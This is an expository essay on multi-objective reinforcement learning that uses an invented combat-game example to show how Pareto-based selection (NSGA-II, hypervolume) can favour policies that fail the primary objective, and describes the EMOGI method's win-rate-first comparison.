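# Pareto Dominance in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning When One Objective Comes First

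## Vector returns, Pareto dominance and the reason for keeping the whole front

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. It searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time.

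Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks where a single reward per step is not enough because the designer has several conflicting objectives. A transport authority wants short journeys and low pollution. A games studio wants a computer-controlled fighter that wins, and may also want it to fight in a certain style. Winning comes first for the studio, because a fighter that never wins is useless to it, however stylish. The transport authority may have no such priority. The standard theory nevertheless treats all objectives alike, for a defensible reason.

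### From one return to several

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The multi-objective Markov decision process changes only the reward function, which now returns a list of numbers, one for each objective. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write the value of a policy π as

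$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

where **r** is the list of rewards at a given step. The result is the policy's vector return: the expected total reward on each objective. In tasks that always end after some number of steps, such as a match in a game, designers often leave out the discount and simply add the rewards up.

An invented combat game has two objectives. The agent earns a reward of 1 for winning a match and 0 otherwise, so its expected total on this objective is its win rate. It also earns a reward for the distance it keeps from its opponent, which totals between 0 and 1 per match. Win rate is the primary objective, and distance is a secondary, stylistic one. In this example, training has produced six policies.

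| Policy | Win rate | Distance kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| E | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 0.75 | 0.65 |

We could rank these six by win rate alone. That ranking breaks down when we consider both columns, because A wins more often than C but C keeps more distance, and we can't tell from the numbers which difference matters more.

### Dominance

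Some comparisons survive. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \ \text{ and } \ \exists i:\ V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}$$

C dominates F, since it wins more often (0.80 against 0.75) and keeps more distance (0.70 against 0.65). This is the only case of dominance among the six policies. From A to E, the win rate falls and the distance rises at every step, so each of these five policies beats each of the others on one objective. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, call two such policies incomparable.

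A policy is non-dominated if no other policy in the set under comparison dominates it. Among the six policies, A, B, C, D and E are non-dominated. This status depends on which policies are in the set, so F would also be non-dominated if C were removed. B comes close to dominating F but keeps slightly less distance. The Pareto front consists of the vector returns of all policies that no available policy dominates. The available policies are all those the agent could follow in the task, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

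Pareto dominance does not depend on the size of a difference. A beats B by 0.01 on win rate and loses to it by 0.50 on distance, yet the two are incomparable, just as A and E are.

### Weighted sums and the policies they miss

The most common way to get a full ranking out of vector returns is linear scalarisation, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For the combat game the score of a policy is

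$$w \cdot \text{win rate} + (1-w) \cdot \text{distance}$$

Weighting the objectives is attractive partly because the designer can apply the same weights to the rewards at each step, which turns the task into an ordinary single-objective problem that standard algorithms can solve.

The ranking then depends on w. A scores highest if w is above about 0.98, B between about 0.42 and 0.98, C between about 0.27 and 0.42, and E below that. D never scores highest alone. Its vector return is exactly halfway between those of C and E, so its score is always the average of theirs. The three tie at w = 3/11, and at any other weight either C or E scores higher than D.

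Suppose that D kept a distance of 0.80 instead of 0.85. It would still be non-dominated, since C keeps less distance and E wins less often. But its point would lie below the straight line from C to E, so for any weights, C or E would have a higher weighted sum than D. A front with this shape is called concave in that region, and maximizing a weighted sum cannot find the policies there.

Roijers and colleagues give an example in which someone wants such a policy. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site that has both but less in total. The owner may well prefer the mixed site, say because it keeps two groups of clients partly satisfied. No prices for the two minerals would make that site the most valuable, so an owner who prefers it is not using a weighted sum.

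Choosing the weights is also a problem. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested weighted sums on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a concave front. In this benchmark, a submarine can reach more valuable treasure by travelling for longer. They trained one learner for each of 11 weightings, spaced 0.1 apart, and averaged the results over ten trials. They compared these learners with Pareto Q-learning, Van Moffaert and Nowé's algorithm, which stores sets of non-dominated vectors and needs no weights. All the methods ended with similar hypervolume (the size of the region that a set of policies dominates), but Pareto Q-learning got there much faster. A set with similar hypervolume can still miss some policies. Across this benchmark and a larger one, Shah and Jeewa conclude that the scalarised learners favoured certain regions of the front and often lost solutions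 they had already found. Evenly spaced weights can also give uneven results with the six fighters, where the same 11 weightings would return B five times, E three times, C twice and A once.

### Tossing a coin between policies

So far the studio has had to choose one of six fixed policies. Suppose the program may toss a coin before each match and play C on heads and E on tails. On average it would win 40% of its matches and keep a distance of 0.85, the same as D. If D were in the dent, with a distance of 0.80, the coin toss would dominate it.

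A mixture policy draws one of several policies at random and then sticks to it. Its vector return is the weighted average of those policies' returns. Mixing can fill in the concave parts of the front, but it helps only between neighbours on the front's outer edge. For example, choosing between A and E with equal probability gives (0.475, 0.55), which C dominates comfortably.

Most modern algorithms randomise differently, choosing afresh among actions in each state. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved that the vector returns of these policies form a convex shape, meaning one without dents, at least when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Researchers had long thought the shape was irregular. Convexity implies that every policy on the front is optimal for some weighting. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024)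 strengthened this result by showing that, when the agent may randomise, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum with all weights above zero. Without randomisation, a Pareto-optimal policy can be one that is not the best under any weighting.

So weighted sums are enough in principle once the agent may randomise. But Lu and colleagues point out that almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the shape, where the policies are deterministic. The policies along the edge between C and E are optimal only at w = 3/11, and even a designer who chose that value could not control which of the tied policies the algorithm returned.

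Roijers and colleagues point out that if randomising is acceptable, the designer doesn't need to store the whole front, because a few deterministic policies at its corners are enough to build the rest. They think the earlier literature had not spelled this out. In the combat game these policies are A, B, C and E. This smaller set, called a convex coverage set, is also enough if the designer's preferences are known to be a weighted sum. The designer needs a policy for every point on the Pareto front only if preferences may take a form other than a weighted sum, several policies are wanted and randomising is ruled out.

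Randomising may not always be acceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who should probably not pick a treatment by coin toss. The game has a milder version of the problem. A player who meets the coin-tossing fighter may face a competent opponent in one match and one who runs away in the next, and neither match need resemble one against D. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the value of the average outcome over many runs from the average of the values of single runs. The two agree for a weighted sum, but otherwise they can favour quite different policies. A commuter whose employer is relaxed about punctuality can offset late days with early ones, while a commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival cannot. Vector returns are averages over runs, so comparing policies by their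 vector returns alone assumes that only the average outcome matters, as it does for the first commuter.

### The argument for keeping the whole front

The reason for keeping five fighters when the game will ship with one depends on the designer's utility function, a function u that turns a vector return into a single number expressing how much the designer values it. Linear scalarisation is one of many possible choices of u. Roijers et al. and Hayes et al. both assume that whoever chooses the final policy is maximising such a function, even if it exists only in that person's head.

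The reason for keeping the whole front is that nobody can write down u while the agent is learning. Roijers and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In the first, the necessary information arrives late. A transport authority may have to pay for pollution at a market price that changes daily. It cannot compute a new plan every morning, so it prepares a set of plans in advance and picks one when it sees the price. In the second, the information is never available as numbers. For example, a new train line would shorten journeys but spoil a beautiful view, and a committee whose members disagree has to decide whether to build it. People in that position often find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to say beforehand how much of the view they would give up to save a minute of travel.

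A believer in the reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues quote from Richard Sutton, would object here. The hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If that is right, a designer could in principle combine all the objectives into one number before training starts. Roijers and colleagues reply that the designer would have to choose a function to combine the objectives and then build a single-reward task whose expected return matches it, and that either step can be impossible or impractical. I think this reply counters the practical advice to combine the objectives early but does little to refute the hypothesis itself.

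The argument also assumes that u is strictly increasing, so a policy's utility goes up if it gains on one objective and loses on none. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to imagine a sensible function that violates this, but the designer does have to state each objective so that more of it is always better. A studio that wants its fighter at medium range should reward closeness to medium range rather than "distance kept", because the fighter can keep too much distance.

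Under these assumptions, C dominates F, so every increasing utility function gives C the higher value. The designer can therefore discard F without knowing u, and can discard every other dominated policy for the same reason.

The designer also cannot safely discard any non-dominated policy, because some increasing utility function ranks it first. The standard construction is the Chebyshev function, which multiplies a policy's shortfall from an ideal point on each objective by a weight and ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall, with the smallest first. (A very small extra term, the sum of the weighted shortfalls, makes the function strictly increasing.) Take D, an ideal point of (1, 1), and weights of 0.2 on win rate and 0.8 on distance. D falls short by 0.60 and 0.15, so both its weighted shortfalls are 0.12. The largest weighted shortfall is 0.20 for E, 0.24 for C, 0.28 for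 F, 0.32 for B and 0.72 for A. A designer with this utility function prefers D, and would have to settle for E if D had already been discarded. With slightly different weights, the function also ranks D first when D sits in the dent that no weighted sum can reach.

Any non-dominated policy that the designer discards might have been the best one, so it is safest to keep them all. Researchers still pursue this goal. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is based on the observation that no single policy is best for all preferences, and aims to approximate the whole front.

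### What it means to know that winning comes first

The utility function that ranked D highest gave distance four times the weight of winning. A studio that puts winning first knows before training begins that this is not its utility function. It therefore knows something about u, even though it cannot write u down.

This affects only the part of the argument that relies on not knowing the studio's utility function. The studio still prefers more of each objective, other things equal, so F can still be discarded safely. But ranking first under some increasing utility function no longer shows that a policy might be best for the studio, since that function may be one the studio couldn't have. The rule is therefore to keep every policy that ranks first under at least one function the studio could have. This rule returns the whole front if the studio could have any increasing function, and may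 return less if some are ruled out.

Hayes and colleagues argue against what they call the axiomatic approach, which takes the Pareto front as the solution from the start. The front is often very large, and an algorithm that approximates all of it can spend much of its effort on policies with very low utility to the user. They recommend first collecting what is known about the user's preferences, then using it to derive the set of policies worth computing.

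One assumption from the literature is that the designer values balance, so for a fixed total over the objectives, a more even split is better. Applied to the six fighters, it leaves only B and C. This assumption is wrong for the studio because it treats a unit of distance and a unit of win rate as interchangeable, but it shows that a little knowledge of the designer's preferences can cut five policies to two without fixing u.

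"Winning comes first" should be able to do something similar, though how much depends on what the studio means by it. Suppose it means that win rate carries at least half the weight. If u is a weighted sum, only A and B can score highest. If u is a Chebyshev function with the same ideal point as before, C can too, because at equal weights it has the smallest worst shortfall. D and E are ruled out in both cases, so the studio can discard two policies that Pareto dominance keeps. But if it has described its priorities incorrectly, it may discard the policy it would have liked best. Neither form of u decides between A and B, so the studio still has to say whether one more win in a hundred matches is worth giving up 0.50 of distance.

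## How selection by dominance keeps policies that fail at the main objective

Many training algorithms don't have room for every non-dominated policy, which the argument for keeping them all assumes. These algorithms hold a population of fixed size and add new policies and delete others in every round, so they must choose between policies that don't dominate one another. Pareto dominance doesn't rank such policies, and the criteria usually added to it treat all objectives alike. With only three places for the six fighters, the best-known selection rule keeps E, which never wins, and deletes B, which wins 94% of its matches and also keeps a fair distance.

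### NSGA-II step by step

Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced the rule in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002) as part of NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by combining them, changing them at random and keeping the best. In reinforcement learning the candidates are policies, usually stored as the weights of a neural network. Critics had complained that earlier algorithms of this kind were slow, could lose good solutions between generations, and made the user set a parameter for spreading the solutions out. NSGA-II was meant to fix these faults. *Fair Feature Selection* (2023) describes selection by Pareto dominance as by far the most popular multi-objective approach in evolutionary algorithms, and EMOGI, a method for training game agents with different styles, builds on the same kind of selection.

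Emmerich and Deutz (2025) describe the procedure in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*. In each generation, the algorithm picks parents by repeatedly drawing two members of the population at random and taking the better-ranked one. It then combines and mutates the parents to produce as many offspring as the population has members. Finally, it ranks parents and offspring together and keeps the better half, which returns the population to its original size.

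The ranking starts with non-dominated sorting. The first layer contains every member that no other member dominates. The second contains every member that is non-dominated once the first layer is removed, and so on until every member is in a layer. The algorithm then fills the next generation layer by layer, starting with the first. When a layer has more members than there are places left, the algorithm keeps those with the greatest crowding distance.

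Crowding distance measures how much empty space surrounds a vector return. For each objective, the algorithm finds the nearest values above and below within the layer and takes the gap between them. It divides each gap by the objective's range in the layer, so that units don't matter, and adds up the results. The members with the highest and lowest values on an objective have a neighbour on only one side, so the algorithm sets their crowding distance to infinity.

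Fighters A to E form the first layer and F forms the second. In the first layer, the range is 0.95 for win rate and 0.90 for distance, so B's crowding distance is 0.15/0.95 + 0.60/0.90 = 0.82.

| Policy | Neighbours | Gap in win rate | Gap in distance | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B only | – | – | infinite |
| B | A and C | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| C | B and D | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
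| D | C and E | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| E | D only | – | – | infinite |

(Emmerich and Deutz average the gaps without dividing by the range. This changes the numbers but not the order.)

If the next generation has four places, the algorithm deletes B. If it has three, the algorithm also deletes C and keeps A, D and E. A wins but has hardly any of the style the studio wanted, D loses most of its matches, and E loses them all. A variant that recomputes the distances after each deletion would keep C instead of D, which is an improvement, but it would still delete B and keep E.

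E is also more likely than most to be chosen as a parent. If the algorithm draws pairs from the six fighters, E beats B, C, D and F and ties with A, so it becomes the parent in 30% of draws, as often as A. B becomes the parent in 7%. The offspring of a fighter that runs away will often run away too, so the population drifts towards fighters that run away.

The infinite distance for end points stops the population from contracting towards the middle of the front, which is useful to a designer who has no priorities and wants to see how far the front extends. But the rule applies to the lowest value on an objective as well as the highest. E would have infinite crowding distance for its win rate alone, because no other policy in the layer wins less often. With only two objectives this makes no difference, since the policy with the lowest win rate on the front also has the greatest distance. With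 three or more, a non-dominated fighter can have the lowest win rate in its layer and middling values on everything else, and still get a protected place.

The algorithm places F in the second layer because C dominates it. F therefore ranks below E, even though F wins 75% of its matches and neither E nor F dominates the other. Discarding F would do no harm if the algorithm kept C. But when it keeps only three policies, it deletes C too, so the studio loses F without keeping any policy that dominates it.

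Real populations have more than three places, and a larger population would have room for B. Suppose that policies existed all along the straight lines joining the five points, and that the algorithm spread a large population evenly along them, as crowding distance encourages. About 37% of those policies would lose more than half their matches. The studio would get its good fighters, but over a third of the places, and of the matches needed to evaluate the policies, would go to fighters it could never ship.

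Lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computing, also selects from the ends of the front. It compares candidates on one objective at a time, in random order, and keeps only the best at each step. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) proves that it selects only candidates on the boundary of the Pareto set. Among the fighters, it selects A when win rate comes first and E when distance does, each half the time.

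### Incomparable does not mean equally good

NSGA-II gives all five policies in the first layer the same rank and uses spacing to choose between them. Which policy it deletes can matter to the studio, because incomparable policies may be far from equal in value. Emmerich and Deutz call two solutions indifferent if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. Under Pareto dominance, two vector returns are indifferent only if they are identical.

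D shows why incomparable policies can't be treated as equally good. It is incomparable with both C and F, because it keeps more distance than either but wins less often. If incomparable meant equally good, C and F would both be exactly as good as D, and therefore as good as each other. But C is better than F on both objectives. Philosophers call this pattern the small-improvement argument. If D were exactly as good as F, any improvement to F should make it better than D, yet C improves on F and is still incomparable with D.

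The economist Amartya Sen examined the general case in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), with individual people's preferences in place of objectives. Under what he called the Pareto-extension rule, society counts one option as at least as good as another unless the second is Pareto-superior to the first, so every incomparable pair becomes a tie. The rule's strict preferences are transitive (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z), but its ties are not. An option can tie with each of two others when one of those beats the other, as D does with C and F. No utility function can reproduce such a ranking, because two numbers that each equal a third must equal each other.

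Sen also showed that a few conditions on a method of social choice single out this rule. One of them is anonymity, which requires the outcome to stay the same if two people exchange their preferences. Anonymity is natural for citizens but wrong for a studio that puts winning first, because exchanging win rate and distance would turn its best fighters into its worst.

*A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* quotes a 2002 complaint by Farina and Amato that Pareto optimality ignores how many objectives improve and by how much. Dominance also ignores which objective improves. When neither C nor D dominates the other, the studio has to choose between them based on its own priorities. An algorithm that chooses by spacing in effect makes that decision for the studio.

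### Scoring whole sets of policies

Some algorithms use hypervolume in place of crowding distance. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area that rectangles drawn from a reference point to each vector return cover together. Emmerich and Deutz describe SMS-EMOA, an evolutionary algorithm that adds one new candidate at a time, then deletes the member of the worst layer whose removal loses the least area.

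With the reference point at (0, 0), the first layer covers an area of 0.705. Removing B would shrink this area by 0.07, removing D by 0.06, C by 0.04 and A by 0.001. Removing E would not change it. Hypervolume therefore suits the studio better than crowding distance does, because B contributes most and E least. But D, which loses 60% of its matches, contributes 1.5 times as much as C, which wins 80%, and 60 times as much as A, which wins most often. An algorithm that repeatedly deleted the smallest contributor until two policies remained would keep B and D.

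E's contribution is zero only because E has the same win rate as the reference point, so its rectangle has no width. Moving the reference point to (−0.1, −0.1) raises E's contribution to 0.015, while A's is 0.002. E, which never wins, then contributes more than seven times as much as A, which wins most often.

Researchers also use hypervolume to compare training methods, including on Atari games. Hypervolume reliably ranks one set of policies above a different set if, for every policy in the second set, the first contains one that is at least as good on all objectives. Most pairs of sets do not meet this condition in either direction. Suppose one training method returns A, B and C, and another returns B, D and E. Every fighter from the first method wins at least 80% of its matches, while two of the three from the second lose most or all of theirs. Neither set meets the condition relative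 to the other, and the second has the larger hypervolume, 0.664 against 0.645.

An expected-utility metric instead asks how well a designer could do by choosing from the set. It needs a probability distribution P over the utility functions the designer might have. For each function, it takes the utility of the best policy in the set S, and it then averages over the distribution:

$$\text{EU}(S) = E_{u \sim P}\left[\max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\right]$$

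In the simplest version, u is a weighted sum, and the weight w on win rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A studio that puts winning first could restrict w to between 0.5 and 1.

| Policies returned | Hypervolume | Expected utility, w from 0 to 1 | Expected utility, w from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D and E | 0.395 | 0.762 | 0.745 |
| B alone | 0.564 | 0.770 | 0.855 |
| A, B and C | 0.645 | 0.791 | 0.855 |
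| B, D and E | 0.664 | 0.830 | 0.855 |

The first row is the set that NSGA-II keeps when it has room for three policies. B alone beats this set on every measure, even when all weights are equally likely. The last column reflects the studio's priority by putting at least half the weight on winning. D and E add nothing to B there, because neither ever scores higher than B under those weights. A adds very little, and C adds nothing. All three sets that contain B therefore score the same to three decimal places, so B, D and E no longer have the advantage over A, B and C that they have in hypervolume.

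The table also shows a weakness of expected utility. When the weights run from 0 to 1, the set B, D and E scores well above the set A, B and C, because many of the imagined designers care mostly about distance and value E. The metric reflects the studio's priority only if the studio puts that priority into P. This demands more of the designer than hypervolume does, although hypervolume also requires choosing a reference point, and the consequences of that choice are harder to see.

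### More objectives make it worse

The studio will probably care about more than one aspect of style, such as how varied a fighter's moves are or how quickly it finishes matches. Emmerich and Deutz point out that when an objective is added, non-dominated policies stay non-dominated and others may join them. In their example of four cars, a BMW dominates a Lincoln limousine on price and speed because it is cheaper and faster. If the buyer also wants a long car, the Lincoln becomes non-dominated because it is the longest of the four. In the same way, F would become non-dominated if it used a greater variety of moves than C.

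A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Take two vectors with m objectives whose values are random and independent. The first dominates the second only if it is higher on all m, which has probability 1/2 multiplied by itself m times. The same holds the other way round, so the probability that neither dominates is

$$1 - 2 \cdot 2^{-m} = 1 - 2^{1-m}$$

This is 50% for two objectives and 75% for three. With ten objectives it is 99.8%, and dominance has almost nothing left to decide.

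A similar argument gives the expected number of non-dominated vectors in a set of 100. Sort the vectors by the first objective, with the best at the top. With two objectives, the vector in position k is non-dominated only if its value on the second objective is better than those of all k − 1 vectors above it, which has probability 1/k. The expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. With three objectives, the vector in position k has to be non-dominated among the top k on the other two, and each additional objective adds another step of the same kind. If the first objective is the primary one, the terms for positions 51 to 100 add up to the expected number of non-dominated vectors from the bottom half on that objective.

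| Objectives | Chance that two vectors are incomparable | Expected number non-dominated out of 100 | Share of these from the bottom half on the primary objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.2 | 13% |
| 3 | 75% | 14.3 | 23% |
| 4 | 88% | 27.9 | 31% |
| 5 | 94% | 43.9 | 37% |

The last column matters most to the studio. As objectives are added, the non-dominated set grows and comes to resemble the whole population, half of which is in the bottom half for winning. With enough objectives, whether a fighter is non-dominated is almost unrelated to how often it wins. One reason is that a policy cannot be dominated if it alone has the highest value on any one objective, so each new stylistic objective adds another way for a losing policy to be non-dominated.

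Trained policies are not random vectors. A second objective adds few non-dominated policies if it tends to rise and fall with the first, but more than the table shows if the two conflict, as winning and keeping away do. Emmerich and Deutz also report that, for uniformly distributed points, the probability of being non-dominated approaches 1 exponentially fast as objectives are added. For problems with many objectives, they recommend using an order stricter than Pareto dominance, together with additional knowledge of the user's preferences.

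### Tiny models and advice that doesn't work

Researchers in evolutionary machine learning have made the same complaint about a different pair of objectives. Users usually want a classification model to make few errors and to be small, since people find small models easier to understand. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, point out that there is general agreement that a low error rate matters more than a small size. Selection by Pareto dominance cannot take account of this. A model of minimal size tends to be non-dominated however many errors it makes, so it can stay in the population for many generations although no user would accept it. An extreme example is a model that ignores its input and gives everyone the same answer. They cite Freitas (2024), *The case for hybrid multi-objective optimisation in high-stakes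 machine learning applications*, for the general point that the Pareto approach does not account for priorities among objectives.

Like E, the tiny model is non-dominated because no other solution beats it on an easy objective. A model can be very small without having learned anything, just as a fighter can stay far from its opponent without being able to fight. Such solutions are also easy for an evolutionary algorithm to find, so they may well appear in the first few generations, before any solution is good at the primary objective.

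Doyle-Finch and Freitas report figures from a related task. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the result, such as a salary of £50,000 instead of £35,000. A good explanation asks for few, small changes and describes a plausible person. Above all, it must be valid, meaning that the model would approve the altered application. An invalid explanation is useless to the applicant, but it can easily score well on the number and size of changes by changing almost nothing.

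They compared an existing algorithm for this task, which selects by Pareto dominance as NSGA-II does, with two versions that select by validity first. The tests covered three types of model and five datasets, each with two definitions of validity, and most settings used about 50 rejected cases. Only 45.2% of the Pareto version's suggestions were valid, with a range of 17% to 67% across settings. The validity-first versions reached 93.7% and 93.5%.

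The gap between 45% and 94% overstates the difference between the methods. The Pareto version returned its whole front, about 4,050 suggestions per setting on average, while the others returned one suggestion per run, about 59 per setting. The other methods selected from the final population by validity first, so their suggestion was valid whenever the population contained a valid one. A user of the Pareto version could apply the same filter to its output, since checking validity takes only one query to the bank's model. A fairer comparison would measure how often each method finds at least one valid suggestion, and how good that suggestion is on the other objectives. However, Doyle-Finch and Freitas used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the Pareto version, which may have favoured it slightly.

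Only 45% of the suggestions that the Pareto version gave the user were valid, even though validity was one of the four objectives it was optimising. The rest were not useful, because a suggestion must be valid to be useful.

The best defence of selection by dominance is that you can filter out the failing policies afterwards. The studio could also do this, by deleting every fighter below some win rate once training has finished. But filtering can't bring back B if the algorithm deleted B in an early generation to make room for E, and it can't recover the training time used to improve fighters that were never going to pass.

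### Filling the gaps in the front

Covering the whole front is still a standard aim in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and some methods are designed specifically to reach the parts that have received too little training.

Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, train a population of policies for simulated robots, mostly with forward speed and energy efficiency as the two objectives. For a given policy, their method computes a direction of change that improves all objectives at once. They chose this direction partly because it assumes no prior preference between the objectives. The method also divides the space of vector returns into sectors and picks a policy at random from the best few in each, so that training advances all parts of the Pareto front.

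This does not guarantee even coverage, so after a third of the training the method gives half of its places to fine-tuning. It finds each policy's nearest neighbour on the current front, selects the pairs that are furthest apart, and trains the two policies of each pair in opposite directions to fill the space between them. It also trains the best policy on each objective further on that objective alone, which extends the ends of the front.

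For the six fighters, the widest gap is between A and B, at 0.50. Filling it would suit the studio well, since it could produce fighters that win about as often as A and keep more distance. The gaps on either side of D are the next widest, at 0.43 each. Fighters between C and D would win between 40% and 80% of their matches, and fighters between D and E would win fewer than 40%. At the far end, the method would train E to keep more distance, although E already keeps the maximum.

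Hu and Luo tested the method on seven robot tasks, with six runs each, and judged it by hypervolume and sparsity. Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies, so it is lower for a denser front. The method had the largest hypervolume on all seven tasks and the lowest sparsity on six. Without the fine-tuning, hypervolume on a two-legged walking task was about 7% lower and sparsity about thirteen times higher.

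Those results are good for the aim Hu and Luo chose, which is reasonable in their tasks. Speed was not declared more important than efficiency, and they want users to be able to pick a different trade-off when their needs change. A user who needs the robot to get somewhere has a different aim. A policy that kept the robot upright while applying almost no force would score very well on efficiency, and policies close to it would help make the front wide and dense. Neither hypervolume nor sparsity would distinguish these policies from ones this user could use.

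Crowding distance can also guide training directly. In *Particle Swarm Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Becerril Torres, Hernández Castellanos and Santana Hermida adapt a method in which each policy in a swarm of 20 moves towards its own best earlier version and towards a leader. The algorithm picks the leader by drawing two non-dominated policies and taking the one with more empty space around it. On two of seven simulated robot tasks with two to four objectives, the method had a larger hypervolume than NSGA-II, SMS-EMOA and two other evolutionary algorithms, but it did poorly on some of the harder tasks. If the swarm consisted of the six fighters, the leader would be A or E in seven draws out of ten. In half of those cases, the other fighters would adjust their networks towards the one that never wins.

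## Comparing win rate first: the EMOGI method

NSGA-II keeps E and deletes B because it treats win rate like any other objective. One remedy is to compare style only between policies that win equally often. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built the EMOGI method around such a comparison in *Generating Behavior-Diverse Game AIs with Evolutionary Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This solves the problem of the fighter that never wins, but it also gives style much less influence than EMOGI's designers seem to have intended. How much influence style has depends on how many matches each policy plays when EMOGI measures its win rate.

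### Running away is not a fighting style

Shen and colleagues, some of whom worked at the games company NetEase, wanted computer-controlled opponents that fight in visibly different ways, because players tire of opponents that all behave alike. Studios can train opponents to imitate recordings of human players, which takes a lot of data, or write the behaviour as rules, which takes expert labour and is hard to maintain when there are many rules. Deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) avoids these problems, but researchers had mostly used it to produce agents that win, with little regard for how they play.

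EMOGI measures style with simple statistics from finished matches. An aggressive fighter tends to finish quickly, so its aggression score is 1 minus the match length (scaled to between 0 and 1). A defensive fighter keeps away from its opponent, so its defence score is the average distance between the two.

Selecting for distance alone would produce a fighter like E, which always avoids its opponent and never attacks. Shen and colleagues wanted what players call hit-and-run, where a fighter stays out of reach but strikes often enough to win. Of the six fighters, B is the closest to this.

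A designer could try to produce such a fighter by adjusting the training reward, for instance by adding a reward for damaging the opponent and a penalty for getting hurt, each with its own weight. Shen and colleagues argue that finding good weights by hand is hard, because a slight change can alter the behaviour unpredictably and only a few combinations give a strong style. (They illustrate this with a schematic diagram, not with measurements.)

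### Evolving the reward along with the policy

EMOGI searches for the reward weights automatically. Each member of its population pairs a policy network with the reward weights used to train it, so two members can play the same game and learn from different rewards.

In each round, EMOGI picks parents and combines their networks and reward weights. It combines the networks by cutting the parents' parameter lists at one point and exchanging the pieces, a method Shen and colleagues chose because it does little harm to performance. It combines the reward weights with simulated binary crossover, which draws new numbers at random around the parents' values. It then adds random noise to both the networks and the reward weights.

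Each child then trains on its own reward using A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of the agent play at the same time. The agent has a policy (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic). Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if worse.

After training, the child plays matches to measure its win rate and its score for each style. Many servers do this work in parallel. Once they have produced as many children as the population has members, EMOGI pools the children with the old population and selects the next population from the pool. The selection follows NSGA-II, which uses non-dominated sorting first and then crowding distance to fill the last places, but EMOGI defines dominance differently.

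EMOGI uses winning both in the training reward and in the comparison that decides which policies survive. The styles also have their own rewards, such as one for damage. EMOGI uses the style scores only for selection, because match length and average distance are known only after a match ends.

### Pairs of win rate and style

Shen and colleagues begin with ordinary Pareto dominance over the style scores, leaving out win rate. To make the fighters win, they then replace each style score with a pair that puts win rate first. A fighter's aggression becomes [win rate, aggression] and its defence becomes [win rate, defence].

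EMOGI compares pairs lexicographically, which means that the style score counts only when the win rates are equal. Write W for a policy's win rate and s_i for its score on style i. Policy π is better than π′ on style i if

$$\pi \succ_i \pi' \iff W > W' \ \text{ or } \ (W = W' \ \text{ and } \ s_i > s_i')$$

Pareto dominance then applies across the pairs, with each pair in the place of a single objective.

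The same win rate stands at the front of every pair. If W is greater than W′, π is better than π′ on the aggression pair, on the defence pair and on any other pair the designer adds. It therefore dominates π′ whatever the style scores are. If W equals W′, the win rates drop out and only the style scores remain. The whole relation reduces to

$$\pi \succ \pi' \iff W > W' \ \text{ or } \ (W = W' \ \text{ and } \ \mathbf{s} \succ_P \mathbf{s}')$$

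where **s** is the list of style scores and ≻_P is ordinary Pareto dominance. Two policies can be incomparable only if they have exactly the same win rate.

Take three new fighters with two style scores each.

| Fighter | Win rate | Aggression | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brawler | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Skirmisher | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| All-rounder | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under ordinary Pareto dominance over all three columns, none of them dominates another. Under EMOGI's rule, the brawler and the skirmisher are incomparable because they win equally often and each scores higher on one style. Both dominate the all-rounder, although it is more aggressive than the brawler and more defensive than the skirmisher. If the brawler's win rate rose to 0.91, it would dominate the skirmisher too, regardless of the 0.70 difference in defence.

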